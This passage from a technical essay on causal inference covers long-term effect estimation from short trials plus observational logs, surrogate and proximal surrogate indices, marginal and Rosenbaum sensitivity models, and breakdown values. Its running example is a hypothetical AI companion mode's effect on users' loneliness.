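Imbens and colleagues test the method on the GAIN job-training data. They treat San Diego as the trial and Riverside as the observational source, sample the Riverside records so that education is related to training, and then delete the education variable. The early outcomes are employment in three successive half-years, and the late outcome is employment in the 20th quarter. With regularisation, the combined estimator reduces the average error of the raw comparison by 68% to 95%, depending on the amount of confounding and the penalty. An estimator based on latent unconfoundedness reduces it by 4% to 40%. Without regularisation, the proxy method sometimes has a larger average error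 than the raw comparison, and in one setting the error is more than four times as large.

These percentages are a little hard to interpret because the 95% improvement occurs with no added confounding, where the observational sample is the whole randomised Riverside trial. The raw comparison is already off by 0.053 there. Hidden education cannot explain that error, so the method must also be correcting something else, perhaps a difference between the counties.

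Ghassami and colleagues object that many applications may not have three outcomes that are each directly affected only by the one before. Loneliness seems to be an example, since an argument with a close friend in week 1 might affect it then and again at month 12 without showing up in the week 2 measurement. Their version uses an outside proxy, a variable related to the hidden confounder but unrelated to the outcomes once treatment and all confounders are fixed. Imbens and colleagues reply that such a variable is often unavailable.

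Van Goffrier, Maystre and Gilligan-Lee (2023), in *Estimating long-term causal effects from short-term experiments and long-term observational data*, avoid the need for proxies by assuming linear relationships. Their model has a serious limitation for studying slow harm, because it lets the treatment affect the late outcome only through the early one. They also estimate the strength of confounding from the average levels of the treatment and the early outcome, which works only if the hidden confounder alone produces those levels.

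### When the logs do not record who used the system

A survey may track people's loneliness for years without asking whether they talk to an AI companion. The ordinary surrogate index can use such data, but it fails if a hidden trait affects both early and late outcomes. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, correct for the hidden trait with two proxies:

- W, present in both sources, reflects the hidden trait but is otherwise unrelated to the treatment, the early outcome and the other proxy. Their example is a test score from before a training programme.
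- Z, needed only in the observational data, may be related to the treatment and the early outcome, but must carry no further information about the late outcome once the early outcome and the hidden trait are fixed. A survey of job-search confidence after the programme might qualify.

The analyst uses Z to find a bridge function h(W, S, X) in the observational data, then averages h within each arm of the trial. The difference between arms is the effect for the trial's population, so applying it to the deployed population requires another assumption.

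Hung and Chen also use Job Corps. They split the participants at random, hide the long-term outcomes in one half and the treatment in the other, and compare the estimates with the trial's actual result. W is whether a person holds a high-school equivalency certificate, and Z is whether English is their mother tongue. Standard errors are in brackets:

| Estimate of the year-4 effect | Weekly earnings | Share of weeks employed (percentage points) |
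|---|---|---|
| Trial benchmark | $15.30 (5.49) | 2.87 (1.14) |
| Surrogate index | $7.05 (3.70) | 0.80 (0.67) |
| Surrogate index with W and Z as ordinary controls | $7.30 (3.69) | 0.84 (0.67) |
| Proximal surrogate index | $16.43 (7.92) | 3.50 (1.96) |

Adding the proxies as ordinary controls barely changes the estimate, but using them to build a bridge function brings it close to the benchmark. Hung and Chen attribute this to trainees giving up early earnings to study. Low early earnings can therefore reflect either investment or low ability, and the ordinary index does not separate the two.

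The match is weaker evidence than it appears. It comes from one random split, so there is no coverage figure, and the 95% interval around $16.43 runs from about $1 to $32, which includes the surrogate index's estimate of $7.05. The choice of Z is also debatable, since someone still learning English in year 3 may have more earnings growth ahead of them.

The larger limitation for AI is that the treatment must work entirely through the early outcome. Hung and Chen acknowledge that no method can recover a direct effect when treatment and late outcome never appear in the same data. In their Job Corps sample, treatment still predicts $8.60 more in year-4 earnings after adjustment for earlier work and earnings. With the proxies, the figure falls to −$0.13, which they read as a sign that the proxies removed the confounding. But this estimate has a standard error of $9.47, so a direct effect of $8.60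 remains quite possible.

### Doubtful proxies and the return to bounds

All three methods produce a single estimate, and analysts can use the data to check only some of the assumptions behind it. In Kawato's design, the trial records the coarse and the detailed measure together, so an analyst can see whether the matrix is nearly singular. In the other two designs, completeness concerns an unobserved trait, so it can't be checked. Analysts can't confirm in any of the designs that the chosen trait covers all the confounding, or that the proxy is excluded where it should be.

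The data sometimes refute the assumptions. If the companion trial had found high scores among 60% of isolated people and 10% of the others, the estimated month-12 rate for users who are not isolated would have been −0.12, which is impossible. A plausible estimate would be much weaker evidence for the assumptions than this is against them.

An analyst who doubts an exclusion can relax it by a stated amount. In the interview example, let e be the extra month-12 risk for people who are lonely at week 4, compared with equally isolated people who are not. If e = 0, the effect is 0.07. If e = 0.40, which is the whole difference in the logs, isolation adds nothing once the score is known, and the estimate is 0.12 again. If e can lie anywhere between these values, and can differ with and without the mode, the effect ranges from 0.07 to 0.12. This range still assumes that isolation explains all the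 confounding.

### What an AI trial and its logs would need to record

The amount people chat in the companion mode is a poor proxy, though it is the obvious one in a company's records, because non-users have no such record and heavy chatting may itself make people lonelier later, which would violate the exclusion condition. Use of the ordinary assistant before the companion mode existed would be a better proxy. Kawato describes a variant of the design that relies on this kind of pre-treatment proxy in both data sources.

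For the companion mode, the three designs would need roughly the following:

| Design | Trial records | Logs record | Main assumption at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kawato | Loneliness score and a long interview at week 4 | Use of the mode, the same score, loneliness at month 12 | The interview captures everything that drives both use and later loneliness |
| Imbens and colleagues | Loneliness at weeks 1, 2 and 4 | Use of the mode, the same three scores, loneliness at month 12 | Week 1 matters later only through week 2 |
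| Hung and Chen | Loneliness at week 4 and an earlier sign of isolation, such as living alone | The same two measures, a second proxy such as late-night use of the assistant, loneliness at month 12 | The mode has no effect that bypasses week-4 loneliness |

In every case, the questions have to match across the two sources in wording and timing. The same person may answer an in-app pop-up and a researcher's questionnaire differently, and that difference would enter the equations as if it were information about isolation. The interview should ask about plausible reasons for the choice, such as a recent bereavement, an illness or a planned move. For the weekly design, Imbens and colleagues advise richer measurements at the first and last points than in the middle, because a very detailed week-2 survey could account for so much of the hidden trait that weeks 1 and 4 add little about it.

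### Choosing experiments that narrow the bounds

A team that trusts none of these proxies can still work out which new experiment would narrow its range the most. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (Maringgele and Etesami, 2026) shows how to do this before running any experiment. For each candidate, the method finds the widest range that could remain across all the results that the existing data allow. The guaranteed reduction in width is the experiment's "potency", and the aim is to find the set of experiments with the most potency for a given budget.

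In the worked example, the target is the share of people who would have an outcome with a treatment but not without it. Observational data alone put this share between 0 and 0.6. Adding an experiment that measures the outcome rate with everyone treated, or one that measures it with nobody treated, guarantees a range no wider than 0.5. Running both experiments guarantees a range no wider than 0.4.

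For the companion mode, the range for the month-12 effect has a width of 1. Following a randomised group with the mode on for a full year would cut the width to 0.5 whatever the result, and also following a second group without the mode would cut it to zero. A four-week trial would not narrow the range at all, as Obradović's result implies.

Maringgele and Etesami also choose among assumptions as well as experiments, and they penalize each assumption according to how hard it is to defend. This matters here because an analyst who ranked the candidates one at a time would discard a short trial, even though the trial becomes informative when combined with an assumption such as treatment invariance.

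Finding the best set of experiments is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of candidates grows. Maringgele and Etesami therefore use the causal diagram to discard experiments that cannot help, which removes 50% to 88% of single candidates on average in their test networks. The approach requires a diagram that the team believes and variables with a limited number of values. It is also pessimistic, because an experiment has zero potency if any possible result, however unlikely, would leave the range unchanged.

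## How much confounding can a long-run conclusion survive?

Under latent unconfoundedness, the estimated long-term effect of the companion mode is 0.12. With no assumption about hidden confounding, the effect could be anything from −0.41 to 0.59. An analyst who thinks latent unconfoundedness is roughly but not exactly true can use a sensitivity analysis to get bounds between these extremes. The analyst chooses a sensitivity parameter, which sets how badly the assumption may fail, and calculates the bounds that follow. As the allowed failure grows, the bounds widen from the single estimate of 0.12 to the worst-case range. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) requires the kind of analysis it proposes to include both extremes as special cases.

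The idea goes back to the dispute over smoking. In 1958 the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain why smokers get lung cancer more often. Cornfield and colleagues replied a year later that, to account for the whole association, such a trait would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which seemed very unlikely (recounted in Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017, *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*). Other findings have not held up as well. A 1990 review of observational studies concluded that carotenoids in food, such as beta carotene, protect against lung cancer. Four years later, a large trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who took beta carotene. Zhao and colleagues think confounding in the earlier studies is the most probable reason for the disagreement.

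The breakdown value is the smallest value of the sensitivity parameter at which the bounds include zero. Duarte (2026) calls it the "robustness value" in *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*.

### Limiting the difference in outcomes

The simplest way to relax latent unconfoundedness is to assume that, among people with the same S(d), the average Y(d) differs by at most δ between those who chose option d and those who did not.

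In the companion example, latent unconfoundedness implies that the month-12 rate would be a = 0.28 for non-users with the mode on and b = 0.22 for users with it off. Each is an average of two rates, one for people who would be lonely at week 4 and one for everyone else. If each of those rates can be wrong by up to δ, then so can a and b. The long-term effect is 0.09 + (a − b)/2, so it lies between 0.12 − δ and 0.12 + δ. The margin of δ doesn't depend on the share p of people who use the mode, because the missing outcomes of non-users contribute an error of up to (1 − p)δ and those of users an error of up to pδ, which add up to δ.

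The breakdown value is therefore 0.12. For the effect to be zero, a would have to be 0.16 and b 0.34. Users would have to be more prone to later loneliness than equally lonely non-users by the full 0.12, both with the mode on and with it off.

Rates must lie between 0 and 1, which narrows the range for larger values of δ. Here, the lower end is 0.12 − δ until δ reaches 0.20, and the upper end is 0.12 + δ until δ reaches 0.10. At δ = 0.90, the bounds again equal the worst-case range.

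In the earlier example of people who plan to move, users have a month-12 rate 0.10 higher than equally lonely non-users, with or without the mode, so δ is 0.10. The bounds are 0.02 to 0.22, which include the true effect of 0.02. Slightly stronger confounding could produce the whole estimate of 0.12.

The two errors can have different limits, δ₁ for outcomes with the mode and δ₀ for outcomes without it. When δ₁ is at most 0.20, the lower end is 0.12 − (δ₁ + δ₀)/2, so the conclusion that the mode does harm holds as long as δ₁ + δ₀ is below 0.24. Econometricians call the boundary where a conclusion stops holding a breakdown frontier. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) draws one for two different assumptions, by finding the breakdown value of one parameter at each setting of the other. Equi-confounding is on the safe side of the companion frontier.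 It puts a at 0.16 and b at 0.28, which are 0.12 and 0.06 away from their values under latent unconfoundedness, so the estimate falls to 0.03 but stays positive.

### Limiting the odds of use

Statisticians more often limit how strongly a hidden factor affects the choice of treatment. The odds of using the mode are the chance of using it divided by the chance of not using it, so a person with a chance of two-thirds has odds of 2. In the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, knowing the hidden factor U would change a person's odds by at most a factor of Γ:

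1/Γ ≤ (odds of use given X and U) / (odds of use given X) ≤ Γ

*Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding* (Dorn, Guo and Kallus, 2021) gives this definition with Λ in place of Γ. If Γ = 1, the recorded traits X account for all the confounding. As Γ grows, the bounds approach the worst-case range. U can stand for any number of hidden traits, or for the potential outcomes.

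For the companion mode, S(d) can be treated as a recorded trait. The trial and the logs together show how many users and non-users have each value of S(d), although nobody observes S(1) for an individual non-user. Suppose 300 people would be lonely at week 4 with the mode on. Of these, 200 are users and 100 are non-users, so their odds of use are 2. Of the 200 users, 120 were lonely at month 12 and 80 were not.

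With Γ = 2, the odds of use must lie between 1 and 4 both among those of the 300 who would be lonely at month 12 with the mode on and among those who would not. The first group contains 120 users, so it must contain between 30 and 120 non-users. The second contains 80 users, so it must contain between 20 and 80 non-users. There are 100 non-users in total, so the second condition puts between 20 and 80 of them in the first group. Both conditions hold if the first group contains between 30 and 80 non-users, so the unseen rate is between 0.30 and 0.80.

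The same count works for any observed rate q. If r is the unseen rate, then r must be within a factor of Γ of q, and 1 − r must be within a factor of Γ of 1 − q. Together these conditions give

max(q/Γ, 1 − Γ(1 − q)) ≤ r ≤ min(Γq, 1 − (1 − q)/Γ)

which is also the formula that Dorn and colleagues use for yes-or-no outcomes. Applied to all four unseen rates, it gives:

| Unseen month-12 rate | Γ = 1 | Γ = 1.5 | Γ = 2 |
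|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users with the mode, lonely at week 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.73 | 0.30 to 0.80 |
| Non-users with the mode, not lonely at week 4 | 0.20 | 0.13 to 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| Users without the mode, lonely at week 4 | 0.50 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Users without the mode, not lonely at week 4 | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.20 |
| All non-users with the mode (a) | 0.280 | 0.187 to 0.387 | 0.140 to 0.480 |
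| All users without the mode (b) | 0.220 | 0.147 to 0.305 | 0.110 to 0.365 |
| **Long-term effect** | **0.12** | **0.03 to 0.21** | **−0.02 to 0.28** |

The lower bound on the effect uses the smallest a and the largest b. For Γ between 1.5 and 9, this bound equals 0.215/Γ − 0.035Γ − 0.06, which reaches zero when Γ is about 1.77.

Each conclusion has its own breakdown value. The data support the claim that the mode harms the people who use it until Γ reaches about 1.95, and the claim that it would harm the people who left it off until Γ reaches about 1.56. Yadlowsky, Namkoong and colleagues note that analysts can use a threshold other than zero (*Bounds on the conditional and average treatment effect with unobserved confounding factors*, 2018). If a company would withdraw the mode only for an effect above 0.05, the evidence for withdrawal breaks down at about 1.37.

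### How to read a breakdown value of 1.77

The marginal sensitivity model limits how strongly the hidden factor affects use, but not how strongly it affects loneliness. The bounds therefore allow for a factor that predicts month-12 loneliness as well as the data permit. A real confounder usually predicts loneliness less well and so causes less bias than the bounds allow for.

The movers show how large this gap can be. At each level of early loneliness they make up 25% of users and 5% of non-users, so planning to move multiplies the odds of use by 5. The true effect in the example is still positive, even though 5 is far above 1.77. Moving is a strong reason to use the mode, but it raises the chance of later loneliness by only 0.50, and most people who become lonely have not moved. A breakdown value of 1.77 means that no factor weaker than this could explain away the harm, but a stronger factor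 might not explain it away either.

The two dials can also give different verdicts on the same confounding. The movers have δ = 0.10, which is below the additive breakdown value. But a month-12 rate of 0.20 among some users, against 0.10 among comparable non-users, is a ratio of 2. If U is the potential outcome itself, Γ must therefore be at least 2, above the breakdown value of 1.77. Each dial spreads the hidden confounding differently, as the rates at the two breakdown values show:

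| Unseen month-12 rate | No hidden confounding | δ = 0.12 | Γ = 1.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users with the mode, lonely at week 4 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Non-users with the mode, not lonely at week 4 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Users without the mode, lonely at week 4 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Users without the mode, not lonely at week 4 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The average effect is zero in both columns. The additive limit lets every rate change by the same amount, even if that more than doubles a low one. With the odds limit, rates in the middle can change a lot while low ones change little. An analyst who expects hidden confounding mainly among people who are already lonely may find the odds version more realistic, but the additive version is easier to explain to people who have never worked with odds. Whether 1.77 is high or low depends on why people use the mode, and the trial offers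 some evidence about that.

### The logs alone break down at 2

Without a trial, the company could apply the same formula to the overall month-12 rates, 0.36 for users and 0.18 for non-users. The estimate at Γ = 1 would be the raw difference, 0.18. At Γ = 2, the non-users' rate with the mode could be as low as 0.36/2 = 0.18, and the users' rate without it could be as high as 2 × 0.18 = 0.36. Each group would then have the same rate with and without the mode, so the breakdown value is 2.

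Although 2 is larger than 1.77, this doesn't show that the raw comparison is sturdier or that adding the trial weakened the case, because Γ limits different confounding in the two analyses. In the logs-only analysis, it limits all hidden confounding, including any that shows up in early loneliness. In the combined analysis, it limits only the hidden confounding that remains among people with the same S(d).

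Neither limit implies the other. If latent unconfoundedness holds exactly, Γ = 1 in the combined analysis. Non-users would then have a month-12 rate of 0.28 with the mode, compared with 0.36 for users, so the logs-only analysis would need a Γ of at least 0.36/0.28 = 1.29. If instead the raw difference is right, Γ = 1 in the logs-only analysis. Non-users would then have the same rate with the mode as users, 0.36, even though only half as many of them would be lonely at week 4. An unmeasured factor would have to offset that early advantage, which requires a Γ of at least 1.37 in the combined analysis.

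The same caution applies to comparing breakdown values from studies that adjust for different traits. A study that adjusts for bereavement leaves less confounding unaccounted for than one that doesn't, so a breakdown value of 1.5 in the first could well be more reassuring than 2 in the second.

### Rosenbaum's model and other dials

Paul Rosenbaum's older model also uses odds, but it compares any two people with the same recorded traits, even if their hidden factors differ. The marginal model compares each person with the average for people with the same recorded traits. If a hidden factor can halve or double the odds relative to that average, two people's odds can differ by a factor of 4. The marginal model therefore allows any confounding that Rosenbaum's model allows at the same Γ, but Rosenbaum's model may need Γ² to allow everything the marginal model allows at Γ. Rosenbaum developed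 his model for studies that match each treated person with a similar untreated one, and Yadlowsky and colleagues extend it to unmatched data.

For a yes-or-no outcome, Rosenbaum's condition means that the odds of the outcome in the unseen group are within a factor of Γ of the odds in the observed group. Applying it separately to each arm of the companion data gives an effect of 0.01 to 0.23 at Γ = 2 and a breakdown value of about 2.19. The marginal model gives a breakdown value of 1.77 from the same evidence, so a breakdown value is hard to interpret if the report doesn't name the model.

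Masten, Poirier and Ren (2025), in *A General Approach to Relaxing Unconfoundedness*, place many of these models in one class. They assume that, among people with the same recorded traits and potential outcome, the chance of treatment lies between two stated limits. The marginal sensitivity model is one special case. Another is a model Masten and Poirier proposed earlier, in which this chance differs by at most a fixed amount c from the average among people with the same recorded traits.

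Analysts can convert between Γ and c. When half of all people use a feature, Γ = 2 allows a person's chance of using it to be between 0.33 and 0.67, which is the same as c = 0.17. When only 5% use it, Γ = 2 allows chances between about 0.026 and 0.095, while c = 0.17 would allow chances from 0 to 0.22. The same value of c can therefore be strict for a popular feature but hardly restrict anything for a rare one. Masten and colleagues also warn that passing several robustness checks is not independent evidence if the checks are mathematically related.

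They leave open whether some other approaches fit their class. One of these uses the share of people for whom an assumption may fail, which Duarte recommends because it can be interpreted directly. If unrestricted confounding affects at most a fraction θ of people, spread evenly over all groups and outcomes, the lower bound on the companion effect is 0.12 − 0.53θ. The conclusion would no longer hold at θ = 0.23, just under a quarter of the population. Bonvini and Kennedy's earlier method makes an independence assumption of this sort. Duarte derives bounds without it, which are at least as wide because the confounded people may be concentrated in the groups or outcomes that affect the bounds most.

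### When one arm's bounds can be subtracted from the other's

The calculations for the companion mode bound the rate in each arm separately, then subtract the highest rate without the mode from the lowest rate with it. The resulting bound is sharp only if both extremes can occur in the same population. *The Missing Corner* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) gives an example in which the rate without treatment can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5 and the rate with treatment is always 0.2 higher. The effect is therefore always 0.2, but subtracting the two ranges, 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5, gives an effect between 0 and 0.4.

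In the marginal sensitivity model with a single observational dataset, subtracting the separate bounds on the two potential outcomes does not make the bounds on the effect wider than necessary. Masten and colleagues prove that learning the distribution of one potential outcome would not narrow the possibilities for the other, so every combination is possible. The same holds in the companion example, where the restrictions on a concern only non-users and those on b concern only users.

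In Rosenbaum's model, subtracting one arm's bounds from the other's can give a wider range than necessary if the same hidden factor must explain both arms. Yadlowsky and colleagues show that their bounds for each arm are as narrow as possible, but guarantee this for the difference only when the potential outcomes satisfy a symmetry condition. The breakdown value of 2.19 comes from treating the arms separately, so it could be higher if one factor had to account for both.

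Combining several sets of logs creates another difficulty. Qi and Xiong study environments, such as countries, in which people respond to treatment alike but take it up at different rates. If the sensitivity model limits the chance of treatment given both potential outcomes together, subtraction is guaranteed to be sharp only when those limits are identical in every environment. Using the same Γ everywhere does not make them identical. With Γ = 2, the chance of use can range from 0.14 to 0.40 in a country where a quarter of people use the mode, and from 0.60 to 0.86 where three-quarters do. In one of their examples with Γ = 2, subtraction puts the upper end about 0.04 too high. The problem disappears if the model limits the chance of treatment given each potential outcome separately. Otherwise, the analyst can search directly for the smallest and largest difference. Subtraction can make the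 range too wide but never too narrow, so it does not exclude the true effect.

### From rates to estimates

The companion example needs only a few rates, but real data contain many recorded traits, and the outcome may be a score. Suppose the company kept the full month-12 loneliness score, from 0 to 30, and users' scores were spread evenly over that range, with an average of 15. With Γ = 2, if non-users had the mode on, each score would be between half and twice as common among them as among users. Their highest possible average is 20, which comes from doubling the weight of the top third of users' scores and halving the weight of the rest. Doubling the weight of the bottom third and halving the rest gives the lowest, 10.

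Dorn and colleagues prove the general formula:

highest unseen average = (1/Γ) × observed average + (1 − 1/Γ) × average of the top 1/(Γ + 1) of outcomes

The cut-off for the top group depends on the recorded traits, since a high score for a sociable 20-year-old may be ordinary for a recently widowed 70-year-old. Analysts estimate the cut-off by quantile regression, which predicts a chosen percentile of the outcome instead of its average. They then estimate the average outcome above and below the cut-off and combine the two averages.

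*Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (Tan, 2022) rewrites the bounds so that their width depends directly on the prediction error of the quantile regression. If recorded traits predicted each user's score to within 3 points, with errors spread evenly, the unseen average could differ from the prediction by at most 1 point at Γ = 2, compared with 5 points when nothing predicts the score. Recording good predictors of loneliness therefore narrows the bounds at a given Γ, even if those predictors are unrelated to who uses the mode.

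The estimators combine several models, any of which could be wrong. For ordinary treatment effects, a doubly robust estimator combines a model of who gets treated with a model of the outcome, and it is correct in large samples if either model is. Dorn and colleagues do something similar for bounds. If the quantile regression and at least one of the other two models are right, their estimates converge to the sharp bounds. If the quantile regression is wrong, the estimates still converge to valid bounds under a similar condition, but these may be too wide, because the true cut-off gives the narrowest bounds and a wrong one can only widen them. For yes-or-no outcomes, the analyst can skip the quantile regression and put the predicted rates into the formula for r.

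*Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (Bellot and Dhir, 2026) aims to replace these tailor-made calculations with a pretrained neural network that takes in a dataset and returns bounds. With 400 samples, the network's bounds were as wide on average as those from a statistical method, but took about 25 milliseconds to compute instead of 1.5 seconds. Bellot and Dhir tested it only on systems of two yes-or-no variables, a much simpler problem than combining a trial with logs.

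### Confidence intervals for a range

Zhao and colleagues use a bootstrap to get a confidence interval for the whole range. The analyst resamples the data with replacement many times, calculates the range each time, and takes a low percentile of the lower ends and a high percentile of the upper ends. In large samples, the resulting interval contains the entire range at least 95% of the time. If Γ is large enough, it therefore also contains the true effect at least 95% of the time.

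Dorn and colleagues use a simpler interval that requires no resampling. It extends 1.96 standard errors beyond each estimated end. An analyst who only wants to know whether the effect is positive can instead subtract 1.645 standard errors from the estimated lower end. In their simulations with 1,000 observations and a yes-or-no outcome, the two-sided intervals averaged 95.3% coverage. The theory requires both the treatment model and the outcome model to be accurate in large samples. For yes-or-no outcomes, Tan's intervals remain valid even if only the treatment model is right.

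These results are for a single observational dataset. When S(d) comes from a trial, the trial's sampling error also matters. If the companion trial had 1,000 people in each arm and we treat the much larger logs as exact, the standard error at Γ = 1.5 is about 0.008 for the lower end and 0.007 for the upper end. The range of 0.03 to 0.21 then becomes a confidence interval of about 0.015 to 0.224. The lower confidence limit reaches zero when Γ is about 1.62, while the estimated lower end reaches zero at 1.77.

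Dorn and colleagues reanalyse data on 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter inserted into the right side of the heart. Assuming no hidden confounding, the procedure lowered 30-day survival by 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 7.8. The sharp bounds include zero at Γ = 1.23. Zhao and colleagues' bounds, which don't use all of the model's constraints, include zero at 1.17. After allowing for sampling error, Dorn and colleagues find evidence of harm only up to Γ = 1.12, which removes about half of the already small margin above Γ = 1, the value for no hidden confounding. A hidden factor that changed the odds of getting the catheter by 12% could therefore be enough to undermine the conclusion, even though the original interval was well away from zero. Doctors may easily have noticed something about a patient's condition that mattered that much without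 recording it.

Unlike the hospitals, companies can randomly prompt some people to try the companion mode. If the prompt affects loneliness only by changing who uses the mode, it is what economists call an instrument. Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model*, combine an instrument with a limit on Γ and get narrower confidence intervals in their numerical experiments. The two assumptions together also have implications that analysts can test, so they may find from the logs that a small Γ is incompatible with a valid instrument.

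## What does the trial reveal about the strength of confounding in the logs?

At week 4, the logs show a raw difference of 0.20 between users and non-users, but the trial estimates the effect of the companion mode at 0.05. If the trial result holds for the deployed population, hidden confounding must account for the other 0.15. In *Hidden yet quantifiable*, De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023) use such a discrepancy to estimate how strong the confounding must be. For each value of Γ, they calculate bounds on the short-term effect from the logs alone, and they reject the value if those bounds exclude the trial's estimate. The smallest Γ they do not reject is a lower limit on the strength of confounding.

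### Rejecting values of Γ

In the companion logs at week 4, the rate for non-users with the mode could be as low as 0.40/Γ, and the rate for users without it could be as high as 0.20 × Γ. For Γ up to 4, the lowest possible effect is therefore

0.5 × (0.40 + 0.40/Γ) − 0.5 × (0.20 + 0.20Γ) = 0.10 + 0.20/Γ − 0.10Γ

| Γ | Week-4 effect, from the logs alone | Includes the trial's 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
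| 1 | 0.20 | no |
| 1.25 | 0.14 to 0.27 | no |
| 1.5 | 0.08 to 0.33 | no |
| 1.69 | 0.05 to 0.36 | yes |
| 2 | 0.00 to 0.40 | yes |

The lower end reaches 0.05 when Γ is about 1.69. A hidden factor would have to be at least that strong to make an effect of 0.05 look like 0.20.

With real samples, the method has to allow for chance:

1. Estimate the average effect from the trial.
2. Starting at Γ = 1, estimate the bounds on the same effect from the logs.
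3. Reject Γ if the trial's estimate lies outside the bounds by more than 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error covers both sources.
4. Raise Γ a little and repeat until a value survives.

In large samples, this lower limit is at or below the true strength of confounding at least 95% of the time. Smaller trials give weaker limits. If the companion trial had 1,000 people in each arm and estimated an effect of exactly 0.05, the limit would be 1.47, even with unlimited logs. With 100,000 in each arm, it would be 1.66.

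The method requires a properly randomised trial. It also assumes that people with the same recorded traits have the same average effect in the trial and the logs, and that every kind of person in the trial also appears in the logs. The logs may include people unlike anyone in the trial, but then the limit comes only from the kinds of people found in both, and confounding among the rest could be far stronger.

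De Bartolomeis and colleagues offer two versions of the test. The first averages the bounds over trial participants and generally needs an observational dataset much larger than the trial. The second averages over the people in the logs and reweights the trial to match them. Analysts can work out the weights if the trial is nested in the observational study, so that people who decline to join are still followed. A company could arrange this fairly easily by inviting a random sample of its customers to join the trial and keeping the logs of those who refuse.

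### Using the two arms separately

The effect of 0.05 is only the difference between the rates in the trial's two arms, 0.30 with the mode and 0.25 without it. The rates themselves imply that non-users would have had a rate of 0.20 with the mode on, half the users' rate of 0.40, so Γ must be at least 2. Without the mode, the rates are 0.30 for users and 0.20 for non-users, which requires a Γ of only 1.5. Because both conditions must hold, the lower bound on Γ is 2.

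The limit from the effect alone is lower because many pairs of rates differ by 0.05, the trial's effect. At Γ = 1.69, the logs can match that effect only if the arms have rates of about 0.32 and 0.27. The actual rates are each about 0.02 lower, which Γ = 1.69 does not allow. Confounding raises the users' side of the raw comparison by 0.10 and lowers the non-users' side by 0.05. A test based on the effect uses only the total of 0.15, so it allows an almost even split between the two sides, which requires a smaller Γ.

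The higher limit requires a stronger assumption. De Bartolomeis and colleagues assume only that the average effect is the same in the trial and the logs, whereas the limit of 2 requires the average of S(1) and the average of S(0) each to be the same. Suppose the researchers' attention lowered the rate of loneliness by 0.02 in both arms. The effect would still be 0.05, and the limit of 1.69 would not change. But the correct rates for the deployed population would be 0.32 and 0.27, and the limit from the separate arms would fall from 2 to 1.70. Both limits hold in the original example because it assumes external validity, but an analyst with a real trial might trust the effect more than the two rates.

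Demirel, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies*, also study the discrepancy one arm at a time. They split it into a part due to differences between the two populations and a part due to bias within the observational study, such as confounding or selective dropout. The size of the discrepancy alone cannot distinguish these parts, so they examine which people it is largest for. If a hidden confounder is responsible, the discrepancy should be largest among people whose treatment and outcome are both hard to predict from recorded traits. A hidden difference between the populations should not make the discrepancy larger among people whose treatment is hard to predict.

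### Simulations and hormone therapy

De Bartolomeis and colleagues test their method on data where they control the confounding. In one test they start from a randomised email campaign with 64,000 customers, take 7,680 as the trial, and subsample the rest so that past spending affects who counts as treated, with a true Γ of 5. They then delete past spending from the data. The method does not reject values of Γ above 5, as the theory requires. It also rarely rejects values just below 5, so its limits on Γ are rather low.

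More data helped only up to a point, because a hidden factor with little influence on the outcome creates little bias, and a small Γ is then enough to explain the discrepancy. If the factor is unrelated to the outcome, the limit converges to 1 however large the true Γ is. The limit converges to the true Γ only if the confounding biases the average effect as much as Γ allows, a condition that De Bartolomeis and colleagues give in their appendix. They also write that the limit converges to the true value if the hidden factor consists of the potential outcomes themselves, but the companion example contradicts this. Its hidden factor is S(1) and S(0), and Γ is at least 2, but the limit from the effect is 1.69.

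Their real-world test uses the Women's Health Initiative, an American study of older women that included both a trial and an observational component. The observational data suggested that hormone therapy protects against heart disease and stroke, while the trial suggested the opposite. Later researchers traced much of the disagreement to how long women had already been taking hormones. De Bartolomeis and colleagues analyse 16,608 women from the trial and 33,511 from the observational study, first including women who had taken hormones for up to 20 years and then excluding all previous users. They compare the lower limit with the critical value, their name for the breakdown value in the observational data, and flag the study if the limit is higher:

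| Outcome and women included | Critical value | Lower limit | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke, up to 20 years of use | 1.172 | 1.207 | yes |
| Stroke, no previous use | 1.017 | 1.052 | yes |
| Heart disease, up to 20 years of use | 1.164 | 1.224 | yes |
| Heart disease, no previous use | 1.017 | 1.009 | no |

A test for any confounding at all would have flagged all four. De Bartolomeis and colleagues regard the last row as a success because excluding previous users removes the known confounder. But the margin is only 0.008, and a lower limit below the critical value doesn't show that the true strength is below it too. A flag is much better evidence, provided the effects carry over from the trial.

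The same rule would not flag the companion logs at week 4, where the critical value is 2 and the limit from the effect is 1.69. The effect estimated from the logs has the right direction but is four times too large, an error that a comparison with zero cannot detect.

### Why the trial gives no upper limit

Biases in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the companion trial had found rates of 0.45 with the mode and 0.25 without it. The effect would be 0.20, the same as the raw difference in the logs, so the limit from the effect would be 1, which is no evidence of confounding. The separate arms would still require a Γ of 1.5, because users would have had a rate of 0.30 without the mode, compared with 0.20 for non-users.

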